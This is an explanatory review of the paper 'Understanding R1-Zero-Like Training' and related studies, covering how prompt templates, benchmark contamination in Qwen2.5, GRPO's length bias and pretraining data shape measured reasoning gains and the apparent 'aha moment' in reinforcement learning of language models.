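# Base models and prompt templates in "Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" (Zichen Liu et al., 2025)

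## What the paper asked and how it tested base models

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), by Liu, Chen and six colleagues, examines where the mathematical ability of "reasoning" language models comes from. A language model first learns from a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. Its developers may then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers. Scores on mathematics tests can rise steeply during this later stage. The researchers asked how much of the rise comes from reinforcement learning, and how much of the ability the model already had.

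Liu et al. make three claims about base models, which are trained to continue text but not tuned to follow instructions. First, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models solve mathematics problems best when given only the question. Second, DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek built its reasoning systems, already writes passages in which it corrects itself. Third, a badly chosen prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds a question, can suppress an ability that reinforcement learning then restores, which makes the model appear to have learned something new.

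Zichen Liu led the project. The other core contributors were Changyu Chen, Wenjun Li and Penghui Qi, and the remaining team members were Tianyu Pang, Chao Du, Wee Sun Lee and Min Lin. The team came from Sea AI Lab, the National University of Singapore and Singapore Management University. Six of the eight, including Liu and Chen, had presented part of the argument in a blog post on 7 February 2025, *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*. The team released the full paper on 21 March, along with its models and code. It received an honourable mention for best paper at a workshop on AI for mathematics in July and appeared at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) that year. The team revised the preprint in October.

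### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and its imitators

After pretraining, developers usually train a model to imitate worked examples (supervised fine-tuning) before applying reinforcement learning. R1-Zero-like training skips supervised fine-tuning and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The name comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek presented in January 2025.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *DeepSeek-R1*. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, and ran 10,400 training steps. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and a program scored every answer. In mathematics, the program gave 1 if the final answer matched the known one and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this a verifiable reward, meaning that a rule computes it and nobody grades the reasoning that led to the answer. DeepSeek added a format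 reward of equal weight for putting the reasoning inside designated tags. Liu and colleagues used only the correctness rule in their own training runs.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, the word-pieces that models read and write. Partway through an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version of the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the beginning. DeepSeek adopted "aha moment" as its name for the appearance of self-reflection during reinforcement learning. Self-reflection here means text in which a model rechecks or reconsiders what it has just written.

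Guo and colleagues illustrate the change with the word "wait", which hardly occurred early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. They also report that they doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and that both accuracy and length jumped at that point. The most striking stretch of the curve therefore roughly coincides with a setting the researchers changed by hand.

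The result drew attention because it seemed to need little human input. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs reasoning benchmarks, judged R1-Zero significantly more important than R1, DeepSeek's more polished model, arguing that R1-Zero removes the human bottleneck. Within days, several groups had repeated the experiment on models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. According to Liu and colleagues' blog post, all of the groups observed the aha moment, typically along with longer answers. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2025) later reproduced the simultaneous rise in scores and answer length with a simpler algorithm and basic rule-based rewards.

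Most of these replications began from Qwen models. *OctoThinker Revisiting Mid Training In the Era of RL Scaling* notes that the same recipe seemed hard to repeat on other popular base models such as Meta's Llama. This is a reason to look at the base models before crediting the algorithm, but it proves little, since Qwen2.5 might simply be a better learner.

### Why the model must sometimes be right already

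This kind of reinforcement learning works only if the base model already gets some answers right, because GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, learns by comparing several answers to the same question. It gives answer *i*, with reward *r*ᵢ, an "advantage"

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

and then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose 2 of 16 answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, no answer stands out, and correctness gives the model nothing to learn from on that question. The same happens when all 16 are right.

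At the start of training, then, it matters most whether the base model ever produces a correct answer. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If each sample is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A model that is right one time in five has a 97% chance of producing a correct answer within 16 tries. The chance falls to 15% for a model that is right one time in a hundred, and to below 2% at one time in a thousand, so nearly every group of answers would give that model nothing to learn from.

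Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek first tried models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, which did not improve meaningfully on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models of 32 billion parameters and up did improve, a difference the team attributes to capacity. Liu and colleagues later got sizeable gains from models as small as 1.5 billion parameters, using easier questions and a base model already strong in mathematics. This suggests that size matters partly because it raises the odds of an early success.

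### One sum, three templates

A base model has learned a probability distribution over text, *p*(text). Given some opening words, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, and repeats. It may therefore continue a question without answering it. After "What is 17 + 26?", a plausible continuation is "17 + 26 = 43", but so is "What is 18 + 27?", because the internet has many worksheets that list questions one after another.

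Reinforcement learning needs a policy, which here means a rule that gives the probability of each answer *o* to a question *q*. The template supplies the link. If *T*(*q*) is the question with the template's text around it, then

π(*o* | *q*) = *p*(*o* | *T*(*q*)).

The model's weights determine *p*, but a person chooses the template *T*. Changing the template turns the same weights into a different policy, with a different score. Liu and colleagues compared three choices of *T*.

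| Template | What the model reads before it starts to write |
|---|---|
| No template | What is 17 + 26? |
| Qwen-Math template | A marker that opens a system message; an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box; markers that close this message and open the user's turn; the question; markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's |
| R1 template | A short description of a conversation in which a User asks and an Assistant first reasons, inside "think" tags, and then answers, inside "answer" tags; the label "User" and the question; the label "Assistant" |

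The Qwen-Math template is Qwen's own chat format, and one of the early replications, SimpleRL-Zero, used it. DeepSeek wrote the R1 template and left out any advice on how to solve problems, because its designers wanted to watch the model's behaviour develop without steering it. The template is still a substantial piece of text, and a model may never have seen anything like it in pretraining. Liu and colleagues call it a mismatch when a template lowers a model's score because it is unlike the pretraining text. The traditional way to test a base model is 4-shot prompting, in which the model reads four solved examples before the question and can copy their pattern.

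"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" tested six base models on 500 questions from the training portion of MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. Three came from Alibaba (Qwen2.5-7B and the 1.5B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Math), two from DeepSeek (DeepSeek-V3-Base and DeepSeek-Math-7B) and one from Meta (Llama-3.1-8B); the number before the B is the size in billions of parameters. Liu et al. first measured whether each model tries to answer at all. They gave its output to a stronger language model, which they told to mark 1 if the text attempts the question, even incompletely or wrongly, and 0 if it goes off topic. They then looked for the template that suited each model and used it to measure pass@8, sampling eight answers per question at a range of temperatures (temperature controls how random the sampling is).

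The paper sensibly measures whether a model tries to answer a question separately from whether it can answer correctly. A low score is weak evidence about a model's mathematical ability if the model drifted into writing more exercises. In an earlier blog post, Liu and colleagues had compared the R1 and Qwen-Math templates and found that the best one varies by model family. The R1 template suited DeepSeek-Math and Llama better, while the Qwen2.5 models followed instructions better under their own chat format. They did not test the bare question, without a template, in that post.

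The gain from reinforcement learning is the final score minus a baseline that depends on the template. If a model starts at 10% under an awkward template and ends training at 40%, the reported gain is 30 points. But if the same untrained model would have scored 30% on the bare question, 20 of those points only recover performance it already had without the template, and reinforcement learning has added 10.

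To measure how much reasoning the training created, the base model's best available score is the better baseline. The full 30 is a poor measure of that, though all of it has real value to a developer who needs the answer in a particular format. DeepSeek's 15.6% comes from the start of a run under the R1 template, so the same caution applies in principle, although the R1 wording seems to suit DeepSeek's models far better than it suits Qwen2.5.

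### Longer answers and the GRPO bias

The paper's other half examines the training algorithm, GRPO. As commonly implemented, GRPO divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length. Each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty of a token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, so the model can drift towards long wrong answers without reasoning any better. Liu and colleagues' corrected version, Dr. GRPO, drops this division and the division by the standard deviation of rewards. In their tests, it made wrong answers much shorter at similar accuracy. They found the same length division in the code of several open projects that use other algorithms, including Open-Reasoner-Zero, so the lengthening of answers during training in those replications is weak evidence that the models are reasoning more.

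### Where the gain could come from

Guo and colleagues often write as if reinforcement learning creates reasoning, and their best evidence comes from a smaller experiment. Alibaba released Qwen2-Math-7B in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, so its pretraining data could not have included transcripts from such systems. After about 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, an exam that took place after the base model's release. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored 7.9% and 4.6%. Memorised answers cannot explain the gap on the 2025 exam. However, the comparison doesn't include a score for the base model before this training under any template, so it doesn't show how much the training added. The pretraining data could also have included self-correcting mathematics, since people had written plenty of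 it on the web before o1 existed.

Another position is that reinforcement learning mostly brings out what pretraining supplied. Some of the best support comes from DeepSeek's team, who state in an appendix that DeepSeek-V3-Base saw a significant volume of reasoning traces in pretraining, and that some of the web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. They describe a base model that can already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning that picks out and strengthens the good ones. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, likewise conclude that pretrained models have substantial potential for complex reasoning. Liu and colleagues lean the same way. The line between the two positions is not sharp, because raising the chance of a correct solution from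 one in a thousand to nine in ten adds nothing that was strictly impossible before, yet gives anyone using the model a new ability. Measuring pass@k at large *k* helps here because it shows how many problems the base model could already solve with enough tries.

The remaining possibility is that part of the measured gain is an artefact, either of a template that lowered the starting score or of contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in the pretraining data. DeepSeek's team removed about six million mathematical texts that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test. They concede that this filter misses paraphrases and that benchmarks from before 2024 may be contaminated. Their model scored 88.1% on China's 2024 national high-school olympiad, against 43.2% for DeepSeek-V3, a conventionally tuned model built on the same base. Memorised test answers cannot explain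 that difference, because the olympiad came after the pretraining data ended. Most of the replications use Qwen2.5, whose pretraining data outsiders cannot inspect, and its high scores on questions given without a template also need explaining.

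## Why Qwen2.5 does best with no template

### Which models answer a bare question

Liu and colleagues first tested whether the six base models answer questions, using GPT-4o-mini to judge the responses. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when given the R1 template. The Qwen2.5 models did best with no template, attempting an answer every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate without a template, and the researchers describe it as a nearly pure base model.

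In the pass@8 test, every model produced enough correct answers for reinforcement learning to reward. The Qwen2.5 models scored highest, ahead even of DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has nearly a hundred times as many parameters as the largest of them. Liu and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why most R1-Zero replications started from Qwen2.5. The ranking is weaker evidence of mathematical ability, because the questions came from the MATH training set, which developers may freely include in pretraining. Some of the models had probably seen many of these questions with their solutions.

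### One model, scores from 0 to 38

The team then measured the accuracy of the two Qwen2.5-Math models on five benchmarks: AIME 2024, AMC (an easier American competition), MATH-500 (500 test questions from MATH), Minerva Math (university-level science and mathematics) and OlympiadBench. The models always generated the most probable next token (greedy decoding), up to a limit of 3,000 tokens. All scores are percentages.

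| Model and prompt | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, 4-shot | 0.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 15.9 | 19.7 |
| 1.5B, R1 template | 0.0 | 9.6 | 21.2 | 6.6 | 2.2 | 7.9 |
| 1.5B, Qwen-Math template | 20.0 | 32.5 | 33.0 | 12.5 | 22.8 | 24.2 |
| 1.5B, no template | 16.7 | 43.4 | 61.8 | 15.1 | 28.4 | 33.1 |
| 7B, 4-shot | 3.3 | 22.5 | 61.6 | 10.7 | 20.9 | 23.8 |
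| 7B, R1 template | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 7B, Qwen-Math template | 16.7 | 38.6 | 50.6 | 9.9 | 16.6 | 26.5 |
| 7B, no template | 20.0 (printed as 0.2) | 45.8 | 69.0 | 21.3 | 34.7 | 38.2 |

Liu and colleagues report that using no template improves scores by about 60% over 4-shot prompting. This is the relative gain for the 7B model, which scores 38.2% with no template and 23.8% with 4-shot prompting, a difference of 14.4 percentage points. The 1.5B model's relative gain is 68%. Compared with Qwen's own chat template, the relative gains from using no template are 44% for the 7B model and 37% for the 1.5B model.

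The AIME score of 0.2% in the original table is a misprint. AIME has 30 problems, so a model that answers each problem once scores 3.3% with a single correct answer. The other four scores in that row add up to 170.8, and an average of 38.2 requires a total of about 191, so the AIME score must be 20.0%, or six problems out of 30. It was presumably entered as a fraction. The appendix repeats the error.

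The 4-shot baseline doesn't look unfairly weak, at least on MATH. Alibaba's own *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives 4-shot scores of 49.8 and 55.4 on MATH, no better than Liu and colleagues' figures on the 500-question subset, MATH-500. Using the bare question instead of the 4-shot prompt raises the 7B model's score by only 12% on MATH-500 but doubles it on AMC, so the headline figure depends a good deal on the choice of benchmarks.

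The strangest results are in the R1 rows, where the larger model gets almost nothing right and does worse than the 1.5B model. Anyone who tested the two models only with DeepSeek's template would conclude that the smaller one was better at math.

### Question-and-answer text in pretraining

Liu and colleagues' explanation is that Alibaba pretrained these models on questions joined directly to their answers. A bare question would then look exactly like the opening of a familiar kind of document, and the natural continuation would be a solution. Pretraining on a question *q* followed by an answer *o* raises the probability of the whole text, which splits into two parts:

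log *p*(*q*, *o*) = log *p*(*q*) + log *p*(*o* | *q*).

Supervised fine-tuning trains the last term, the probability of a good answer given the question. A model trained on many such texts has in effect already had some supervised fine-tuning, with the bare question as its prompt. If this is right, R1-Zero-like training on Qwen2.5 doesn't really skip that stage. Liu and colleagues advise more care in using these models to reproduce DeepSeek's result.

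Alibaba's own publications confirm that the pretraining data contained question-answer pairs, many of them written by chat models. Yang and colleagues report that the chat model Qwen2-72B-Instruct extracted and refined pairs from mathematical documents and also wrote new ones. A later chat model tuned for mathematics produced more synthetic data, and the final corpus came to over a trillion tokens. Yang and colleagues don't say what share of the corpus these pairs made up or how they were formatted. The answer may have followed the question directly, as Liu and colleagues infer, or it may have come after a label such as "Solution" or inside chat markers.

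The scores give some support to this explanation. The chat template lowers the 7B model's MATH-500 score by 18 points, which would be odd if the question-answer pairs had mostly carried Qwen's chat markers, since the template should then have been familiar.

The hypothesis also has to explain why Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, answered questions without a template just as reliably. According to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the developers added the Qwen2.5-Math training data to the general models' pretraining, along with synthetic mathematics, code and knowledge text from chat models. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) state in *Qwen2 Technical Report* that they had also mixed instruction data into pretraining to improve instruction following, as with earlier Qwen models. These reports document a way that every Qwen2.5 base model could have learned to answer questions. No published experiment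 removes that data to check whether the models stop answering questions without a template. Liu and colleagues did train a Llama model on concatenated question-answer pairs, but to test how much reinforcement learning could then improve it.

### Memorised benchmarks

Another possible explanation is that Qwen2.5 had already seen the test questions during training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang et al., July 2025) tested this by cutting benchmark questions short and letting the models continue. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the start of a MATH-500 question about when 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and then solved it correctly. Llama-3.1-8B invented a different, multiple-choice question about divisors.

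Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly, compared with Llama's 2.4%. Neither model completed any question exactly on a version of LiveMathBench released in May 2025, well after the Qwen2.5 models. The general Qwen2.5-7B completed 21.2% of the MATH-500 problems exactly. The Math model's higher rate suggests that its specialised corpus also contained the problems.

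*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) applied a similar test to SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and found no systematic advantage for Qwen over Llama. This is evidence against the objection that Qwen is simply good at guessing how a sentence ends. On mathematics, the paper found the same split between old and new benchmarks, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B scoring 58.0% on MATH-500 and 0.0% on AIME 2025.

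Alibaba had tried to prevent this by filtering the pretraining data against benchmarks including MATH, according to the Qwen2.5-Math report by Yang and colleagues. They discarded a text if it shared a run of 13 tokens with a test item and their longest common subsequence also exceeded a ratio of 0.6. The second condition keeps harmless texts that share only a common phrase with a test item, but it may also have kept reworded problems or long pages that contained a test problem. Yang and colleagues mention AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 only when they describe the filter for later training stages.

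Recall seems to inflate Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score most on AIME 2024. When Wu and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question without a template, the model averaged 18.3% on the full questions and 14.2% with 60% of each question deleted. On AIME 2025, the same deletion reduced its score from 6.9% to zero. AIME 2024 is therefore close to useless as a test of this model's reasoning. MATH-500 is less compromised, since the deletion reduced the model's score from 68.5% to 31.0%. Even there, the model may recall a question without recalling its answer and still work out the solution.

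### The template effect on unseen tests

If memorization explained the whole advantage of omitting the template, the advantage should vanish on tests the model had never seen. This can be checked with results from Wu and colleagues' appendix, which they use mainly to measure contamination. The table below gives their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy is averaged over 16 sampled answers, and the last column shows the relative loss in accuracy when they added Qwen's chat template.

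| Test | Questions completed exactly from first 60% | Accuracy, no template | Accuracy, chat template | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 68.5% | 48.8% | 29% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 49.5% | 35.3% | 29% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 18.3% | 11.5% | 37% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 11.4% | 8.9% | 22% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 6.9% | 3.5% | 49% |
| LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 9.5% | 5.8% | 39% |

The template lowers the model's score by about the same proportion on the tests it had not memorised as on those it had. The numbers of correct answers are small (33 without the template and 17 with it, out of 480, on AIME 2025), so the exact percentages are not very reliable. But the template lowers the score on all six tests. It also does so for the general Qwen2.5-7B, whose AIME 2025 average drops from 7.9% to 0.6%. With greedy decoding there is one exception, on AIME 2025, where Qwen2.5-7B solves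 two problems with the template and one without.

A comparison with the instruction-tuned versions of both models also suggests that format matters. Alibaba had trained these versions on the chat template, and using it barely changes their MATH-500 scores. Under greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scores 83.6% without the template and 82.2% with it, while its base model falls from 72.2% to 50.6%. The instruction-tuned model presumably inherited the same contaminated pretraining, so the difference is its familiarity with the format.

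### Random rewards and new arithmetic

Wu and colleagues wanted to explain why, in earlier reinforcement learning work, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 even when the reward was random or favoured wrong answers, while Llama gained little or nothing. They repeated the experiment and compared the scores during training with the 72.2% the model got before training when given the question without a template. Much of the apparent gain came from the model adapting to the template, and its scores largely converged on what it could already do without one. This strongly supports Liu and colleagues' warning about baselines. Wu and colleagues also take it as a sign of memory recall, but that doesn't follow, because a model could return to its old score through either memory or skill.

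Their better evidence on that point comes from problems that could not have leaked. They wrote a program that builds random arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained on 700 problems and validated on 300, separately for 5-step and 10-step expressions. Because the answers often run to many decimal places, a right-or-wrong reward would almost never have paid out. They used a graded one instead, where *a* is the model's answer, *b* the true value and ε a tiny constant:

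*r* = 1 − 0.5 · min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|*a* − *b*| / (|*b*| + ε), 1).

If the correct answer is 100, an answer of 110 loses the full 0.5 points for absolute error and 0.05 for relative error, so its reward is 0.45.

Only correct rewards gave steady gains. Qwen2.5-Math-7B eventually passed the best reward it had reached in 16 attempts per problem before training, which is evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than restore a lost score. Random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards, which reward wrong answers, caused performance to collapse. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also needed correct rewards, but it never passed the best reward it had reached in 16 attempts before training.

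Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains from random rewards on MATH-500 come from contamination, and they propose a mechanism. GRPO limits how far one update can move a token's probability, typically to within 20% of its old value. A token at 0.5 can move only between 0.4 and 0.6, but a token at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, so its probability can rise all the way to 1. Training can then strengthen outputs the model already gives high probability, including memorised answers, whatever the reward. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studies training with random rewards on data its authors believe was new to Qwen2.5-Math, and argues that such updates mainly change how random the model's output is.

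However, this conclusion is too strong. The experiment does not isolate contamination, because long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in more than its novelty, and the reward was also different. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that these surprising training effects can occur without contamination, and that a model's existing strength on a task predicts them better. Its cases include two sets of puzzles from the KOR-Bench benchmark, on which both Qwen and Llama were strong without signs of contamination.

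### Looking for the memory inside the model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (January 2026), Yan, Li and colleagues looked for the memorised answers inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They compared the base model with a version trained on spurious rewards, meaning rewards unconnected with good reasoning. On MATH-500, this training made the correct answers more probable but the text as a whole less probable. In Llama and OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, both became less probable.

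Yan and colleagues looked for where the change occurred by copying internal activations from the trained model into the base model, one layer at a time, and checking which copies restored correct answers. This and other probes suggested that layers 18 to 20 of 28 trigger retrieval. They then restored the base model's weights in those layers of the trained model. Accuracy on the MATH-500 questions they had classed as leaked fell from 98% to 86%, compared with 78% for the base model. Accuracy on LiveMathBench stayed at 70%.

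This is good evidence that some of the gain depends on a localised mechanism that matters little on new problems. It is less certain that the mechanism is memory, because Yan and colleagues classed a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That definition would also include questions the model could always solve but had been getting wrong because the format was unfamiliar. They also treat Minerva Math as contaminated because its scores changed a lot, although Wu and colleagues' audit found almost no verbatim recall there.

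In a more selective test, Yan and colleagues built a detector for leaked questions and damped 50 neurons in layer 19 only when the detector fired. It fired on 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that had gone from wrong to right, and the damping made 19 of them wrong again. It never fired on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. The damping therefore reversed about 15% of the improvements, though memory could also be spread across more than those 50 neurons. Yan and colleagues attribute the small gains on LiveMathBench to format, since the same questions improved whether the reward was correct, incorrect or random.

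### Both explanations can be true

The two accounts are compatible and may partly describe the same documents. A benchmark problem posted online with its solution is question-answer text. Alibaba's chat model extracted and refined question-answer pairs from existing documents, which could have turned a leaked problem into the kind of text Liu and colleagues describe. Removing the template would then help in two ways, by signalling that an answer should come next and by matching the opening of particular memorised solutions.

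Pretraining on question-answer text explains the 100% answering rate and the lower scores with a template on new tests, but not why a model can produce the second half of a MATH-500 question. Contamination explains that and much of the AIME 2024 score, but not the template effect on AIME 2025. Contamination is also not unique to Qwen2.5. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports contamination scores on MATH of 45.9% for Qwen3-4B, 51.2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 70.8% for Falcon3-3B-Instruct, against about 15% for Pythia-1.4B, an older reference model. If other families have also memorised benchmark problems, memorisation alone does not explain well why Qwen2.5 in particular needs no template.

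On the present evidence, the format explanation better explains why the bare question works best, while contamination better explains why some of the resulting scores are so high. The answering-rate experiment used only MATH training questions, which the models may have seen. It would be easy to repeat the experiment on problems written after the models' release, which would show whether Qwen2.5 answers any bare question or mainly familiar ones. Finding out how it learned to do this would take access to Alibaba's pretraining data, or a comparable experiment on a model with public data, such as Olmo 3.

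## Self-reflection before reinforcement learning

DeepSeek's team gave R1-Zero no examples of self-correction and no reward for it, yet the model came to recheck its work much more often during training. *DeepSeek-R1* presents this behaviour as emerging from the training itself. The team had skipped supervised fine-tuning partly because human-written solutions often leave out explicit reflection and verification, so a model that imitates those solutions has little chance to learn either.

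Their main evidence is a count of ten words that suggest reflection: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The team compiled the list from words proposed by three experts. The count rose five- to sevenfold during training. If this is a count per answer, the rise is less impressive, because the answers also became many times longer and longer text contains more uses of words like "but". The late spike in "wait" is better evidence, since the word had been nearly absent before.

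### Reflection at epoch 0

In a February 2025 blog post, Liu, Chen and colleagues argued that self-reflection was not new in the replications of R1-Zero. They found it "at epoch 0", before any reinforcement learning, in four of the five model families they tested. These were Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math, DeepSeek-Math and Microsoft's Rho-Math; the exception was Llama-3.x. They sampled eight answers to each of 500 MATH questions at each of ten temperatures, which makes 40,000 answers. Qwen2.5 models reflected the most, writing phrases such as "recheck" and "try again".

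Much of this reflection did not lead to a better solution, and Liu and colleagues call such reflection superficial. In answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they found passages that confirmed a correct result or corrected a wrong one, but also one that changed a correct 12 to a wrong 4 and others that kept rechecking without reaching an answer. Most of the reflection keywords from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B appeared in wrong answers. But that model scores only 33% on MATH-500 under the same chat template, so most keywords would appear in wrong answers even if reflection were unrelated to accuracy.

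The blog post also describes how reinforcement learning might build on such passages. The team trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, a puzzle about combining three or four numbers to reach a target. An answer earned 0 if the program could not parse it, 0.1 if it was well formatted but wrong, and 1 if it was correct. Until step 88, the model mainly learned to format its answers and finish within the length limit, so long, failed answers disappeared and the average length fell. After that, it earned more by trying more combinations, and its answers grew longer. On this account, the base model already retries, mostly without success, and training makes the retries effective. In a separate run on MATH problems, the number of reflection keywords did not rise and fall with answer length, so length is a poor measure of reflection.

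### Detecting reflection in DeepSeek-V3-Base

The early critiques did not cover DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. A defender of the original claim could reply that Qwen models reflect because of their unusual pretraining data, and that reinforcement learning still created the behaviour in R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues therefore hosted DeepSeek-V3-Base themselves and gave it 500 MATH questions in the R1 template. They measured reflection as follows:

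1. The model writes eight answers to each question, over a range of temperatures.
2. A program searches the answers for 15 words and phrases, such as "recheck", "reconsider", "double-check" and "think again".
3. GPT-4o-mini sorts the answers into four categories: off topic or incoherent, an attempt without reflection, an attempt with reflection, and nothing but Python code.
4. The team cross-checks the two results and counts a question if at least one of its eight answers contains reflection.

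The two methods are cross-checked because both make mistakes. The keyword search flags one answer for the phrase "check again", but the phrase only describes increasing a variable for the next step in a search for a multiple of 23 that is 4 more than a multiple of 89. GPT-4o-mini wrongly flags an answer in which the search for the largest multiple of both 3 and 4 below 500 tries 496, rejects it and moves on to 492. However, the cross-check misses reflection that uses none of the listed phrases, even when GPT-4o-mini detects it, because an answer must also contain a keyword to count.

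Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3-Base produced "a decent amount" of self-reflection. In an answer about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", then gave the correct formula for the number of elements in the first *n* rows. In another answer, it wrote "Aha!" when it used a trigonometric identity, which suggests discovery more than correction.

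The team left "wait" and "try again" off its list of 15 keywords because both often produced false positives. But the Pascal's triangle passage depends on those two phrases, and none of the three excerpts the team prints from DeepSeek-V3-Base contains a listed keyword. The method therefore probably misses much of this model's reflection. Omitting "wait" also makes it difficult to compare the results directly with DeepSeek's claim, because DeepSeek's best evidence concerns that word. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's reasoning, reports that "wait" and "alternatively", which is also missing from the list, often signal reconsideration.

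The counting rule has the opposite effect and makes rare reflection look common. If 5% of one model's answers contain reflection, and the answers are independent, at least one of eight answers will contain it on about 34% of questions. If half of another model's answers contain reflection, the figure is over 99%, so a tenfold difference between the models shrinks to about threefold.

Even Llama may not be an exception. The blog post listed no reflection keywords for Llama-3.1-8B, but Liu and colleagues report in the paper's appendix that Llama models often wrote "think again".

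### From DeepSeek-V3-Base to R1-Zero

Liu and colleagues then gave the same questions to R1-Zero. It reflected more often than its base model and corrected most of the base model's wrong answers. Its answers were also eight to nine times as long. The table gives average lengths in characters and leaves out answers that hit the length limit.

| Type of answer | DeepSeek-V3-Base | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
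| Correct | 621 | 4,965 |
| Incorrect | 1,039 | 8,206 |
| Unformatted | 881 | 7,870 |

Correct answers lengthened by about the same factor as incorrect ones, so GRPO's length bias, which favours long wrong answers, is unlikely to explain the growth on its own.

These results bear on three different claims:

- Reflection exists before reinforcement learning.
- Reinforcement learning makes reflection more frequent or more useful.
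- Reinforcement learning creates reflection.

The DeepSeek-V3-Base samples show that reflection existed before R1-Zero's training, which is good evidence that reinforcement learning did not create it in R1-Zero. The comparison with R1-Zero shows that reflection became more frequent, but not that it became more useful. This evidence does not fully support the blog post's title, *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, because a behaviour can exist in a base model and still become far more common at a particular point in training, which is most of what DeepSeek's team observed.

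### Models that began with little reflection

The case that reinforcement learning creates self-reflection is stronger in some other models. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang et al., 2025) applied R1-Zero-like training to ten base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek-Math families, using about 8,000 problems per run and rewarding only correct answers. During training, GPT-4o checked the models' answers to OlympiadBench questions for four behaviours: backtracking, verification, setting subgoals and enumerating cases.

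Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B showed these behaviours from the start and barely changed. In Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, verification and enumeration rose three- to fourfold from a low level. Mistral-Small-24B changed the most, with verification and backtracking rising from nearly 0% of answers to about 50%. Replications based on Qwen2.5 were therefore poorly suited to finding an aha moment, since reflection in those models had little room to increase.

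The starting rate was nearly 0% but not zero, and GRPO can directly reinforce only what a model already writes occasionally. Still, a rise from almost none to half of all answers is about as close as this kind of training can come to creating a behaviour. The new behaviour also looks genuine in the example that Zeng and colleagues give, where the trained model substitutes its first solution back into the original expression, finds that it fails, and writes "let's try another possibility" before reaching the right answer.

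### DeepSeek's later account

DeepSeek's team expanded their paper for *Nature* in 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, peer reviewers' comments led them to describe the model in less human terms and to clarify what data it was trained on. The expanded paper still presents the aha moment as a sign of the model's "self-evolution".

Guo and colleagues respond to the challenge only indirectly in the supplement. They state that DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data added on purpose. But they acknowledge that this material contains reasoning traces, which are a plausible source of the self-correcting passages Liu and colleagues found.

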